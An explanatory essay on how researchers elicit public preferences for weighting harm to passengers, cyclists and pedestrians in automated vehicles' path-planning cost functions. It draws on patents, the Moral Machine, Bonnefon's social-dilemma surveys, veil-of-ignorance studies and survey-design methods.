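# How to find out how a society wants machines to trade off lives

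## What the machine needs to be told, and the four ways to find it out

An automated vehicle is a car, truck or bus whose software steers, accelerates and brakes in place of a human driver. The software repeatedly picks a path for the next few seconds, and each possible path gives passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles slightly different chances of injury or death. Somebody therefore has to decide how to weigh harm to one of these people against harm to another. The engineers who write the software can decide this on their own, but the people who bear the risk have a fair claim to a say. Researchers in psychology, economics, philosophy and transport engineering have several procedures for finding out what those people think. Elicitation is the general name for any way of learning what people value, whether by asking them, watching them or having them reach agreement.

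Organizations that allocate donor organs face a related problem, since giving a kidney to one patient means withholding it from another. Weights elicited from people have already been used to make those decisions. Choices on the road are harder to see because each one shifts only a tiny amount of risk.

### How a vehicle picks a path

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner in enough detail to show where the question arises. The software generates many candidate paths from the vehicle's current position. For each path, it estimates the probability of a collision with each nearby road user and the harm that collision would cause. It excludes paths above a maximum acceptable risk as long as a safer one exists. It then computes a single number for each remaining path, follows the path with the lowest number,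 and repeats the process a moment later.

The formula that produces the number is a cost function, and the machine takes whichever action has the lowest expected cost. Risk is only one part of that cost. Geisslinger and colleagues also include progress towards the destination and comfort, and they point out that a vehicle that accepted no risk of collision could not drive at all. In what follows, a weight is the number in a cost function that sets how much harm to one person or group counts relative to harm to another. Designers cannot avoid weights by leaving other people's risk out of the sum, because that gives those people a weight of zero.

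Weights matter even when no crash is near. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, made this point early. His *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016) lists lane position, following distance and the gap left for a pedestrian as choices that all carry some risk of a crash. Once programmers write these choices into software, a small imbalance in risk turns into actual crashes.

His main example comes from a Google patent by Dmitri Dolgov and Christopher Urmson, *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning*. When a car is in the middle lane between a large truck and a small car, the software moves it off centre, towards the small car. The inventors say this is because trucks tend to wobble, while Goodall presumes it is because hitting the small car would do less damage overall. Either way, he expects truck drivers to have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars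 over millions of miles, and nobody would have asked the people in the small cars. The inventors also attach a weight to each nearby object, and they leave a wide gap beside motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians because hitting them has more serious consequences.

Similarly, a designer might have the car follow at a greater distance behind vehicles that do unusual damage in a collision, which are mostly heavy ones. Goodall observes that the car could then crash more often with small, cheap cars, and if poorer people own most of those, the safety measure would unintentionally shift risk on to them.

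The cyclist's case also involves the passenger's time. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, showed 18 experts a video in which an automated vehicle comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but a solid double line forbids crossing into it, and the passenger has a meeting to get to. Waiting delays the passenger, squeezing past endangers the cyclist, and crossing the line breaks a rule and could endanger anyone coming the other way. The experts consistently put safety first and were more flexible about the line. A human driver decides such cases by feel and may decide the next one differently, but a manufacturer has to write one policy for every vehicle it sells.

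Car designs shifted risk between people before automation. Stanford CIS (2012), the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford's law school, gave the example of antilock brakes without electronic stability control, which lower the risk of a fatal collision for people outside the car and may raise it for those inside. Automation adds a formula that people can inspect and change, but designers do not always use it to consider everyone's risk. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), recent planning methods minimise only the risk seen from the automated vehicle's perspective, which generally differs from the risk other road users face.

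### Probability, severity and weight

For each person whom a manoeuvre might hurt, the cost function needs a product of three numbers:

expected harm = probability × severity × weight

The manoeuvre's total safety cost is the sum of these products. Engineers can estimate the first two factors from sensors and crash records, but no crash record contains the third. To estimate severity, Geisslinger and colleagues fitted a model to American crash data that predicts the chance of serious injury from the two parties' masses and speeds and the angle at which they collide.

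Another Google patent, *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2015), includes a calculation of this kind, and Goodall reprints its risk table. In its example, an automated car has stopped behind a large truck that blocks its view of a traffic light. The car could move into the left lane to see better, at some risk. The inventors give every bad event a magnitude and a probability, and multiply the two to get a penalty.

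| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with the large truck | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Collision with an oncoming vehicle | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| Collision with a vehicle coming from behind in the left lane | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| Collision with a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| Loss of the camera's present view | 10 | 10% | 1 |
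| Loss of another sensor's present view | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| Interference with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% or 0% | 50 or 0 |

If the car plans no right turn, the penalties add up to 8. Teller and Lombrozo value full knowledge of the light at 100 and suppose that moving raises the chance of reading it correctly from 60% to 90%, a gain of 30. The gain exceeds the penalties by 22, which is above a threshold of 10, so the car moves. If the car plans a right turn, the penalties add up to 58 and it stays where it is.

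Goodall and the inventors both say that these figures are illustrations, so they should not be taken as the settings of a real car. (Waymo, the successor to Google's project, received a further patent under the same title, Teller and Lombrozo (2022), but a patent does not prove use.) Still, the table shows what kind of judgement somebody has to make. It treats one pedestrian collision as equal to 2,000 missed turns. It also rates that collision five times as bad as one with an oncoming vehicle. Because the magnitude column combines severity and weight, a reader cannot tell how much of that difference comes from the pedestrian's worse injuries and how much from a view that harm to pedestrians should count for more. Anyone who wants to consult the public has to separate the two first, since a survey is a poor way to learn how badly a collision injures someone.

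A change in a magnitude does not always change what the car does, either. With no turn planned, the pedestrian figure would have to rise from 100,000 to 1,300,000 before the car would stay behind the truck. In other situations, a much smaller change is enough to change what it does.

### Why the direction of a preference may not be enough

For example, manoeuvre A might give a cyclist 3 units of fatal risk, where a unit could be one chance in a billion, while manoeuvre B gives the cyclist 1 unit and the occupant of a car 3 units. Death is equally severe for both people, so severity can be left out of the comparison. If the occupant has a weight of 1 and the cyclist a weight of w, the total weighted risk is 3w for A and w + 3 for B. The two are equal when w is 1.5.

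| Weight on the cyclist (w) | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cheaper manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | A |
| 1.2 | 3.6 | 4.2 | A |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | neither |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | B |

Suppose a survey finds that a large majority want cyclists to count for more than car occupants. That puts w above 1, but the planner still can't choose between A and B, because it should take A if w is 1.2 and B if w is 2. The turning point is 1.5, because B takes 2 units of risk from the cyclist and adds 3 to the occupant, and 3 divided by 2 is 1.5. If B added only 1 unit to the occupant, the turning point would be 0.5, and knowing that w is above 1 would be enough to choose B. A vehicle in traffic meets turning points of every size, so its planner will eventually need the value of w.

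The best-known surveys on the subject use dilemmas in which somebody certainly dies. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected some 40 million responses, a driverless car must kill one party or the other. Suppose the choice is between a cyclist, whose death has weight w, and the car's occupant, whose death has weight 1. Probability and severity are equal on both sides, so a respondent who spares the cyclist shows only that w is above 1. An article in The Conversation, written when the results came out in 2018, made the same criticism using an infant and an elderly passenger. People lean towards sparing the infant, but that does not settle whether a car should choose a 10% chance of killing the infant over a 50% chance of killing the passenger. By the formula above, it should, unless the infant counts for more than five times as much as the passenger.

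Answers about certain deaths may also not carry over to small risks. The formula treats a 1% risk of death for each of a hundred people like the certain death of one, and many people do not. Goodall gives the example of trapped miners, for whom rescuers will spend far more than the value of a statistical life. That value is the sum that people together would pay for small risk reductions expected to prevent one death. He suggests that the value of a life in the calculation should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. If he is right, a weight taken from dilemmas with certain deaths may be wrong for choosing a lane position, even when multiplied by the small probability of a death.

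### Roles, conduct and personal characteristics

Weights can attach to people's conduct as well as to their roles as cyclists, pedestrians or car occupants. Geisslinger and colleagues subtract part, but never all, of a person's risk from the total when that person is responsible for the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule. Drivers of motor vehicles always carry a small responsibility because of the mass of their vehicles. The software assesses conduct only crudely and cannot distinguish a pedestrian who steps out carelessly from one who is running for his life.

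The Moral Machine measured preferences about personal characteristics such as age, sex and social status, but some laws forbid weighting lives by them, and Geisslinger and colleagues leave them out. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, also reports that present systems cannot reliably detect age, sex or status, and cannot always count the people in front of them. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, so he knows the subject but also has a stake in it.

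Even when everyone has equal weight, personal characteristics can affect the machine's choice through its estimate of how severe each person's injuries would be. Goodall cites figures by which a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die in a given crash as a 20-year-old, so a planner with equal weights and a very accurate injury model would steer towards the young. His own example is a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. If the car minimises total harm, it hits the one with the helmet, which many people would find unfair. The public therefore has to decide which facts the severity estimate may use, as well as what the weights should be.

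### Do real vehicles face such dilemmas?

Dilemmas in which deaths are certain come from the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it on to a track where it will kill one. In the version for automated vehicles, a child runs out in front of a tunnel and the car cannot stop in time. The car must either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its occupant.

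Many engineers and some philosophers think this is a bad guide to driving. Goodall lists their reasons: a real car has more than two options, nobody can predict the outcome of most crashes, sensors give only probabilities, and few drivers have ever faced such a choice. In the tunnel, for example, the car could also swerve part of the way in case the child moves. On the road, its software may calculate a 90% chance that it has detected a pedestrian and a 70% chance that she will step out. Hölzer goes further and argues that in an emergency the car should by default brake and stay on course, because swerving adds dangers that the software cannot estimate.

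Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, whose book Hölzer is reviewing, defend the cases as thought experiments. They argue that leaving out the probabilities lets us see the moral question clearly. Hölzer accepts this for philosophy but not for a book that advises regulators, and he notes that they later insist that regulation must take probabilities into account. Goodall sees another use for the cases, as stress tests. The helmet example exposes a fault in a policy of minimising harm that might go unnoticed for years in ordinary traffic.

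The critics seem right about the scenarios, but the vehicle still needs weights, because it distributes risk on every journey, even if it never meets a dilemma. A rule to brake in emergencies doesn't determine how closely the car should pass a cyclist in normal driving. Hölzer himself warns that a system with fewer crashes overall may still shift danger from people in vehicles to those outside.

To test how much the formula matters, Geisslinger and colleagues ran three planners through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. The first counted only its own vehicle's risk, the second ignored risk, and the third, their own, gave equal weight to each of its principles for distributing risk. They compared the 100 highest risks in each group of road users. Pedestrians and cyclists faced significantly lower risks under the third planner than under the first, while the vehicle's own risk was about the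 same. The results for harm in the simulated accidents were less clear. Harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under these two planners, which the researchers attributed partly to the small number of accidents. The simulation is weak evidence about real roads, partly because the other road users did not react to the vehicle, but it shows that changing the formula alone can move risk from one group to another.

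### Four ways to find the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues chose equal weights only as placeholders. They write that the actual values should come from a social consensus among all road users. They propose user studies as a next step but do not otherwise settle how to obtain that consensus. There are four main ways to do so.

In a survey, researchers put hypothetical cases to a sample of people and infer stated preferences from the answers. They get percentages, such as the share of respondents who would protect the cyclist. If the cases vary enough in the numbers and risks at stake, researchers can also estimate w.

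In observation, researchers infer people's preferences from what they do, buy or accept. These are called revealed preferences. Researchers might record what buyers pay for a safer car or how much room drivers give a bicycle. The result is a rate at which people trade risk against money or time, or a typical distance. Dolgov and Urmson already propose to take their lateral distances from human driving.

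In deliberation, a group of citizens, usually drawn by lot, receive information and discuss the question before they answer it. They produce recommendations with reasons, and sometimes votes from before and after the discussion. The article in The Conversation favours this kind of process because a survey like the Moral Machine leaves out the reasons for people's preferences.

In a negotiation, parties with something to gain or lose, such as manufacturers, cyclists' associations, insurers and government departments, bargain until enough of them can accept the terms. The result is usually a text, which might set a minimum passing distance or list facts that no planner may use. Engineers then have to work out which values of w are compatible with it.

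## Choosing whom to ask and in what role

Surveys, observation, deliberation and negotiation all start from some group of people, and the choice of group can determine the result. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, splits the work of giving a machine a society's values into three decisions: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those people think (measurement), and how to combine their views into one (aggregation). Baum argues that designers must make all three decisions at the start. They can't leave standing to a vote, because somebody first has to decide who votes on it. For example, women in the United States and other countries first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

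People who favour consultation often say that programmers have no right to impose their values on everyone else. Baum replies that programmers still shape the outcome when they pick the group, the questions and the method of combining the answers.

### Who gets a say

People with standing help to set the weights in the cost function, which is different from having a weight in it. For example, a four-year-old can have full weight without having any say in what the weights are.

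The narrowest group an organiser could choose is the people who buy or ride in the vehicles. Baum points out that a car that learns its driving style from its occupants gives standing only to them. In his example, a faster journey suits the occupants, but a slower one saves energy and is better for almost everyone else. He cites a study in which the energy efficiency of automated vehicles varied by 13% depending on how engineers programmed them.

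Road users are a much wider group, and almost the same people as residents, since nearly everyone walks along a street at some time. Residents are the natural people to ask about a law, because it will bind them. However, a small group that bears much of the risk, such as motorcyclists, has little influence on a total in which each resident counts once. An organiser can recruit extra motorcyclists to measure their views reliably. Whether those views should count for more than the group's share of the population is a question of aggregation.

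Some people who bear the risk cannot answer. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and Baum thinks leaving children out may do little harm if their parents have standing, because parents care so much about their children's interests. This may be too hopeful for traffic, since a parent who answers as a driver may think of the child in the back seat and forget other people's children on the pavement. For people who cannot be reached, Baum proposes a proxy who tries to state the views they would hold. The organisers then have to choose the proxy and decide how to question him.

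Baum also asks whether to exclude people who would teach cars to drive dangerously. Somebody would have to define who they are, and could abuse that power. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, he considers people who rig the process and calls for governance as well as ethics to counter them.

### The social dilemma

Even within one group, people answer differently as moral judges, as buyers and as voters. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) found this in six online surveys of American residents. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and paid them 25 cents each.

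In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The researchers also asked for the most moral way to program cars, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. In the second survey, only 23% of 451 people approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved.

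The third and fourth surveys asked about buying. In the third, 259 people imagined themselves in the car, either alone or with another person such as a family member. Even with a family member in the car, their average moral rating of the sacrifice was above the midpoint of the scale. But on a scale of 1 to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative was 19, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In the fourth, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms three times. The algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 as one to buy.

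Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because each person gains from a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. Imagine a town where everyone both walks and rides in cars, and where a car occasionally has to kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians. If a resident has 1 unit of risk of being the passenger in such an emergency, they have 10 units of risk of being one of the ten pedestrians. The table shows the resident's total risk of death from these emergencies.

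| Resident's own car | Other cars save the greater number | Other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Saves the greater number | 1 | 11 |
| Protects its passenger | 0 | 10 |

The resident avoids 1 unit of risk by buying a protective car, whatever the others buy. Everyone else can reason the same way, so each person ends up with 10 units of risk instead of the 1 they would face if all the cars saved the greater number.

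A government could resolve the dilemma by making such cars compulsory, but participants disliked the idea. In the fifth survey (376 people), average support for legal enforcement stayed below the midpoint of a 100-point scale in every scenario, even when the car's software would save ten lives. In the sixth (393 people), the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warn that a rule could cause more deaths than it prevents if it delays the adoption of cars that crash less often.

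The warning rests on what people said about imaginary purchases, and the researchers say that attitudes to such a new issue may not last. The surveys also described the moment of the crash rather than the yearly risk. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that a safety feature is in someone's interest if it improves his chances beforehand, however an accident later turns out. By that test, the compulsory rule would benefit every resident of the imaginary town. People shown the risks this way might object less to the rule.

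### Passengers, pedestrians and observers

Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, randomly assigned participants in Germany to answer as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. They showed them sketches in which a car had to kill either its passenger or between one and ten pedestrians. Participants answering as pedestrians were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those answering as passengers were the least willing. All three groups became more willing as the number of pedestrians grew, but those answering as passengers remained less willing than the others even when there were ten pedestrians.

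Observers may not be a good stand-in for the impartial public, because their answers can depend on the sample. Mayer and colleagues tested a scenario with several passengers in the car and one pedestrian on the road. In a group recruited mainly on a university campus, with an average age of 25, observers' answers fell between those of passengers and pedestrians. In an online panel with an average age of 48, observers answered much as the passengers did.

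When the choice was between one life and another, most people in the campus group chose to sacrifice the passenger, whereas only 23% of Bonnefon's American participants approved of that. The countries, samples and wording all differed, so nobody can say which of them produced the gap.

### Drivers and citizens

Transport economists call a similar split the consumer-citizen duality. When a government considers a new road or speed limit, these economists usually multiply the expected change in casualties by the value of a statistical life and the change in travel time by the value of an hour, then compare the two. Both values usually come from people's choices as travellers, such as between a faster route and a safer one. Critics object that these private choices may not show what the same people want from public policy.

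Mouter, van Cranenburgh and van Wee (2017), in *Do individuals have different preferences as consumer and citizen?*, studied how people trade off travel time against safety in both roles. People gave safety more weight relative to speed as citizens than as drivers, and the same researchers offer ten reasons for this in *The consumer-citizen duality*. The difference can reverse a decision. Suppose that a higher speed limit would save 200,000 hours a year, worth €2 million at €10 an hour, and cause one extra death. The limit should go up if a statistical life is valued at €1.5 million, as people's choices as drivers might imply, but not if it is valued at €3 million, as their choices as citizens might imply.

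One reason for the split may be that the two roles involve different decisions. In the usual experiment on travel time, people imagine spending their own money to shorten their own journeys. *Value of Time a citizen perspective* contrasts this with how people think the government should spend tax money to save time for many travellers, and tests eight framings of the choice.

People do not always value safety more when they answer as citizens, though. Economists who compare private safety goods with public safety measures typically find that people value the private ones more highly. Those comparisons often change the safety measure along with the role, so it is hard to tell which one causes the difference.

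### Answers from behind a veil of ignorance

To take people out of their roles, the philosopher John Rawls asked what principles they would choose for a society if they did not know their own place in it. He called this condition the veil of ignorance. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, turned the idea into a survey procedure and tried it in seven experiments with over 6,000 participants. Participants first imagine that they have an equal chance of being any of the people affected, and say what they would selfishly want. They then give their moral judgement on the ordinary version of the case.

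In one experiment, 735 people considered a car that could either hit nine pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. The veil group imagined having a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger and a 9 in 10 chance of being one of the pedestrians. The control group imagined the reverse odds, so they also had to think about probabilities and other people's positions, but not impartially. Afterwards, the veil group was more in favour of programming cars to save the greater number.

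*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) applied the procedure to a hospital's last ventilator. A 65-year-old patient arrives just before a 25-year-old, and whichever patient gets the ventilator will live to 80. The table shows the share of participants in the larger of two studies who thought it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient.

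| Participant's age | Without the veil exercise | After the veil exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

The exercise removed the difference between age groups, although the last figure comes from only 37 people and excludes participants who failed a comprehension check. With them included, the figure is 55%.

The procedure has a drawback for finding weights, because it pushes people towards equal weights from the start. Someone who has an equal chance of being each person in the scene, and who cares only about surviving, will want the car to minimise deaths, as a planner with equal weights would. This makes the procedure poorly suited to finding out whether people think cyclists deserve extra protection, for instance because cyclists endanger others less than drivers do.

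People behind the veil of ignorance do not always choose to maximise the total. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* applies the veil to the choice of principles for AI. According to PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, people behind the veil in all five studies were more likely than others to choose the principle of helping the worst off over that of maximising the total. The two principles differ less clearly in the car dilemmas, where everyone stands to lose the same thing.

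### One's own view and society's view

A survey question can also leave people unsure whose opinion they should give. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko (2021), in *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?*, tested this with 529 participants, mostly students at universities in seven countries. Each person rated one statement from one to five stars. Some rated the statement that it is acceptable to allow autonomous cars to make ethical decisions, with no further instruction. Others were also told to give either their personal opinion regardless of society's or society's opinion regardless of their own. The rest rated equivalent statements about experienced human drivers.

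In the plain wording, autonomous cars scored 0.80 stars below human drivers. Asking for the personal view closed 0.42 of that gap, while asking for society's view made almost no difference (it widened the gap by 0.02). Caro-Burnett and Kaneko treat the plain answer as a mixture:

plain answer = (1 − λ) × own view + λ × society's view

λ is the share of the plain answer that comes from what people believe society thinks. It equals the distance from the personal view to the plain answer, divided by the distance from the personal view to society's view, which gives 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.02), or about 0.96. People who saw the plain statement therefore seem to have answered almost entirely for society.

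The estimate is rough because each person saw only one wording, and the calculation assumes that the wording made no difference to statements about human drivers. The experiment also measured acceptance of machines that make ethical decisions, not how such machines should weigh harm. But a survey about weights could easily have the same fault, and asking for the two views separately would avoid it with little effort. Bonnefon and colleagues did something similar in their first survey. Participants gave a median of 85 for how carmakers should program cars and 70 for how they expected carmakers to program them.

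### A public rule or a setting for each passenger

A public rule binds people who are passengers one day and pedestrians the next, so it seems right to ask people as citizens when setting it. The question should include a description of the rule, the fact that it applies to every car, and the risks to everyone affected. Buyers' answers still help predict whether people will accept the cars. But if a regulator treated them as the public's values, people who can afford a new car would be setting the risks for those who cannot.

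Asking people to answer as citizens has a weakness too, because they can praise a car they never intend to ride in without giving anything up. Their moral approval also doesn't imply support for a law, as the opposition to compulsory rules in Bonnefon's surveys shows. A regulator who wants to measure that support has to ask about the law directly.

Alternatively, each passenger could choose a setting. This would respect people's consciences and let anyone who wished accept more danger to spare others. It might also help sell the cars. *Moral Decision Making* reports Gogoll and Müller's argument that cars will be hard to market if their ethics do not match what buyers want, though it considers personal ethics settings highly unlikely. Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether a buyer who knowingly picks a setting is to blame for the harm it does.

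The main objection is that the people outside the car have no say in the setting. If every resident of the imaginary town chooses freely, each has a reason to choose protection for themselves, and they all end up with the higher risk. Many passengers would never choose a setting, and the car would then need a default, as Baum observes, which somebody else has to set. These objections seem decisive wherever a setting moves risk on to other people. A government could set a minimum level of protection for those outside the car and let passengers only raise it. But a parent who raised it would also be choosing for the children in the back.

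### Drawing the sample

Organisers can rarely question everyone who has standing, but they can draw a random sample from a list of the whole population, so that each person has a known chance of selection. If 1,000 people answer, a share near 50% will usually be within about 3 percentage points of the true figure, but only if the people who refuse to answer resemble those who agree. Refusals can bias citizens' panels chosen by lot in the same way.

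In a quota sample, the organisers recruit people until they have set numbers of each sex, each age group and perhaps each region. The sample matches the population on those features, but within each group it contains whoever was willing to take part. *Life and death decisions*, a study of preferences about automated vehicles, calls its samples of 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons "quasi-representative", a modest term that would suit most samples of the public.

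A volunteer sample consists of people who chose to take part, like the visitors to the Moral Machine's website. A larger sample reduces chance error but not the bias caused by differences between people who volunteer and people who don't. Even a diverse population can yield a narrow set of respondents. Rafiee, who surveyed Australians through the website SurveyMonkey in *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, is therefore wrong to suggest that the diversity of Australia's population ensures a representative sample.

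Unrepresentative samples can still show that roles matter. Mayer and colleagues assigned roles at random, so the gap between passengers and pedestrians in each experiment was not due to different kinds of people ending up in each role. But the gap may be larger or smaller in the wider population, and a planner needs to know how large it is there.

Researchers often try to repair a sample by reweighting it, which means multiplying each answer by a correction factor so that every group has its proper share. The ventilator study can serve as an example. Without the veil exercise, 53% of participants thought it acceptable to favour the younger patient, but fewer than one in ten of them were 60 or over. In a town where 20% of adults are aged 18 to 30, 50% are 31 to 59 and 30% are older, the estimate becomes:

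0.2 × 66% + 0.5 × 47% + 0.3 × 33% ≈ 47%

The correction turns the majority into a minority. It also makes the result less precise, because each of the 73 older people now counts about three times. The 764 answers are about as precise as 500 from a sample with the right mix of ages. After the veil exercise, however, the same correction leaves the result at 61%, because all the age groups answered nearly alike.

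Reweighting works if the older people in the sample answer as other older people would. Huang and colleagues recruited theirs through Prolific, a website for online studies, and people over 60 who use such a website may differ from those who do not. Correcting for age cannot remove that difference, and the answers would not reveal it. Reweighting also cannot represent a group that is missing from the sample. The youngest participants in the ventilator study were 18, so it has no answers from children to give more weight.

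## Running a choice survey and turning the answers into weights

A planner needs a value for w, the weight on harm to a cyclist relative to harm to a car occupant, but few people could name one if asked directly. Researchers therefore usually ask people to choose between outcomes, then calculate which weights best explain the choices. When the options differ in several features at once and each person chooses many times, the survey is called a discrete choice experiment.

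### Choosing the features

A feature is anything about an outcome that varies from question to question, such as the victim's age, and its levels are the values it can take. If researchers leave out a feature that respondents care about, respondents fill it in for themselves. Someone told only that a pedestrian is in the road may imagine that the pedestrian ran out without looking. The weight on pedestrians will then include an unknown amount of blame.

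One way to find the right features is to ask people which ones they consider relevant. For *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 people on a university campus and gave them short traffic scenarios. In one, an empty car with failed brakes is heading for a cashier and a lawyer on a crossing. Participants rated the relevance of each feature on a prepared list from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). They could also add their own features, and they added environmental harm and energy efficiency. Their ratings of some features, such as the legality of the car's action, differed between life-and-death scenarios and ordinary driving.

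The same researchers criticise the Moral Machine because its designers did not explain how they chose its features, which makes the answers hard to interpret. People might spare children because they seem more vulnerable and less able to get out of the way, or because they have lived fewer years. Engineers need to know which, because if a child is slow or fragile, the planner's estimates of probability and severity should already reflect that, and a weight based on the same facts would count them twice.

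Each extra feature also makes the survey harder to run. With six features of four levels each, there are 4,096 possible outcomes and more than 8 million pairs of outcomes, so researchers can ask about only a tiny fraction of the pairs.

### Three question formats

In a forced choice, people see two outcomes and must pick one. They cannot choose to treat the outcomes alike, which is a drawback if many people want to. The questions are quick to answer, but each answer shows only whether a person's w is above or below one turning point. Researchers can move the turning point by changing the number of victims. For example, a respondent who saves one cyclist rather than one occupant, but two occupants rather than one cyclist, has a w between 1 and 2.

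A slider lets people set the point at which their choice changes. In one experiment in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, participants programmed a car that could drive either towards pedestrians or into a wall, which would endanger its driver. The researchers set the driver's risk of injury at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. At each level, participants could tell the car always to take one of the two courses, or use the slider to set the risk to the pedestrians above which it should drive into the wall.

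If a participant sets the slider at 15% when the driver's risk is 30%, she judges the two courses equally bad, so she gives the pedestrians together twice the driver's weight. The other four questions test whether her answers fit the cost function. If they do, she will set the slider at 45% when the driver's risk is 90%. If she leaves it at 15% every time, no single weight describes her view.

A slider's position has a clear meaning here because it stands for a risk. Other scales are vaguer, such as the one in Bonnefon and colleagues' first survey, which ran from protecting the passenger to minimising casualties. *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* describes simulated cars whose courtesy towards other road users, on a scale from 0 to 1, follows the distribution of that survey's answers. The two ends of the scale describe policies, but nobody told the participants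 what a car set to 0.7 would do, so the people who built the simulation had to decide.

In a person trade-off, researchers ask how many people of one kind a programme would have to save to be as good as one that saves a given number of another kind. If a respondent thinks saving 150 car occupants is as good as saving 100 cyclists, her w is 1.5. In *Preferences for life saving programs* (1994), Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney used surveys of about 3,000 households to study such trade-offs. For the median respondent, saving one 20-year-old was equivalent to saving seven 60-year-olds. A 20-year-old has only about three times as many years left to live as a 60-year-old, so remaining years do not fully explain the median respondent's answer.

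An exchange rate like this can go straight into a cost function, but people find the question hard, and some give extreme answers or say that no number would be enough. If five people answer 1, 1, 2, 7 and 1,000, the mean is about 202 and the median is 2, so the result depends almost entirely on how the researchers combine the answers. A series of forced choices with different numbers of victims seems a good compromise, because each question is easy and the answers together still narrow down w.

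### Building and checking the questions

A small survey needs carefully chosen questions, whereas a website with millions of visitors can pick questions at random because it will collect answers to a huge variety of them. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, December 2025), for example, describes a survey of 89 people at a Dutch university. The aim was to produce an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores a car's possible actions by their ethical features. It works like a cost function with the sign reversed, so the car takes the action with the highest score.

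The survey used the five features that people had rated most relevant in earlier work: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the legality of the car's action, and the victim's age. It also added environmental harm. Age was labelled "fair innings", after the idea that everyone should have the chance to live a certain number of years.

A computer program then picked the questions. It started from a rough guess at the weights and looked for a set of questions whose answers should leave as little uncertainty as possible about all the weights together. A question that everybody answers the same way is of little use, because many different weights would lead to the same answers. The program produced 30 questions, and each participant answered 24 of them. Each question offered two possible actions by the car and a "no choice" answer, under which the car would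 do nothing.

In 12 of the questions, which the researchers call critical, both actions led to severe injury or death. In the other 18, both led to a minor injury or none. The researchers kept these two groups of harms apart because they expected people to avoid the severe harm every time, whatever the other features were. This made the other features easier to study, but nobody had to weigh a severe injury against a minor one. The researchers filled that gap with a rule that the car always chooses the less severe group of harms.

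Ten people tested the survey beforehand. Some objected to outcomes that combined a death with little or no psychological harm, so the researchers limited the critical questions to moderate distress and severe trauma. Software that assembles the options often produces implausible combinations like these, and people may then stop taking the questions seriously or imagine some other story that makes sense of them.

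The survey also included checks on the participants. In one question, one option was better on every feature, so anyone who chose the other was probably not paying attention. A repeated question can show whether people answer consistently, and an attention check shows whether they read the instructions. The researchers removed two people, leaving 87.

As further evidence that people were responding to the content, they report that participants switched between the first and second option 56% of the time from one question to the next. This evidence is weaker, because someone clicking at random would switch about half the time. Their model's accuracy is more useful evidence. It predicted 70.1% of answers correctly early in the survey and 69.1% late in the survey, so people do not seem to have become much more careless as they went on.

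### What the Moral Machine found

The Moral Machine is a much larger survey of a similar kind. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. The website opened in June 2016 and was eventually available in ten languages. Visitors saw drawings of two possible outcomes, each with a group of one to five characters dying, and clicked on the one they preferred.

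Each session had 13 questions. One was entirely random, and two focused on each of six features: the number of victims, their species (human or pet), age, sex, fitness and social status. The software also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas.

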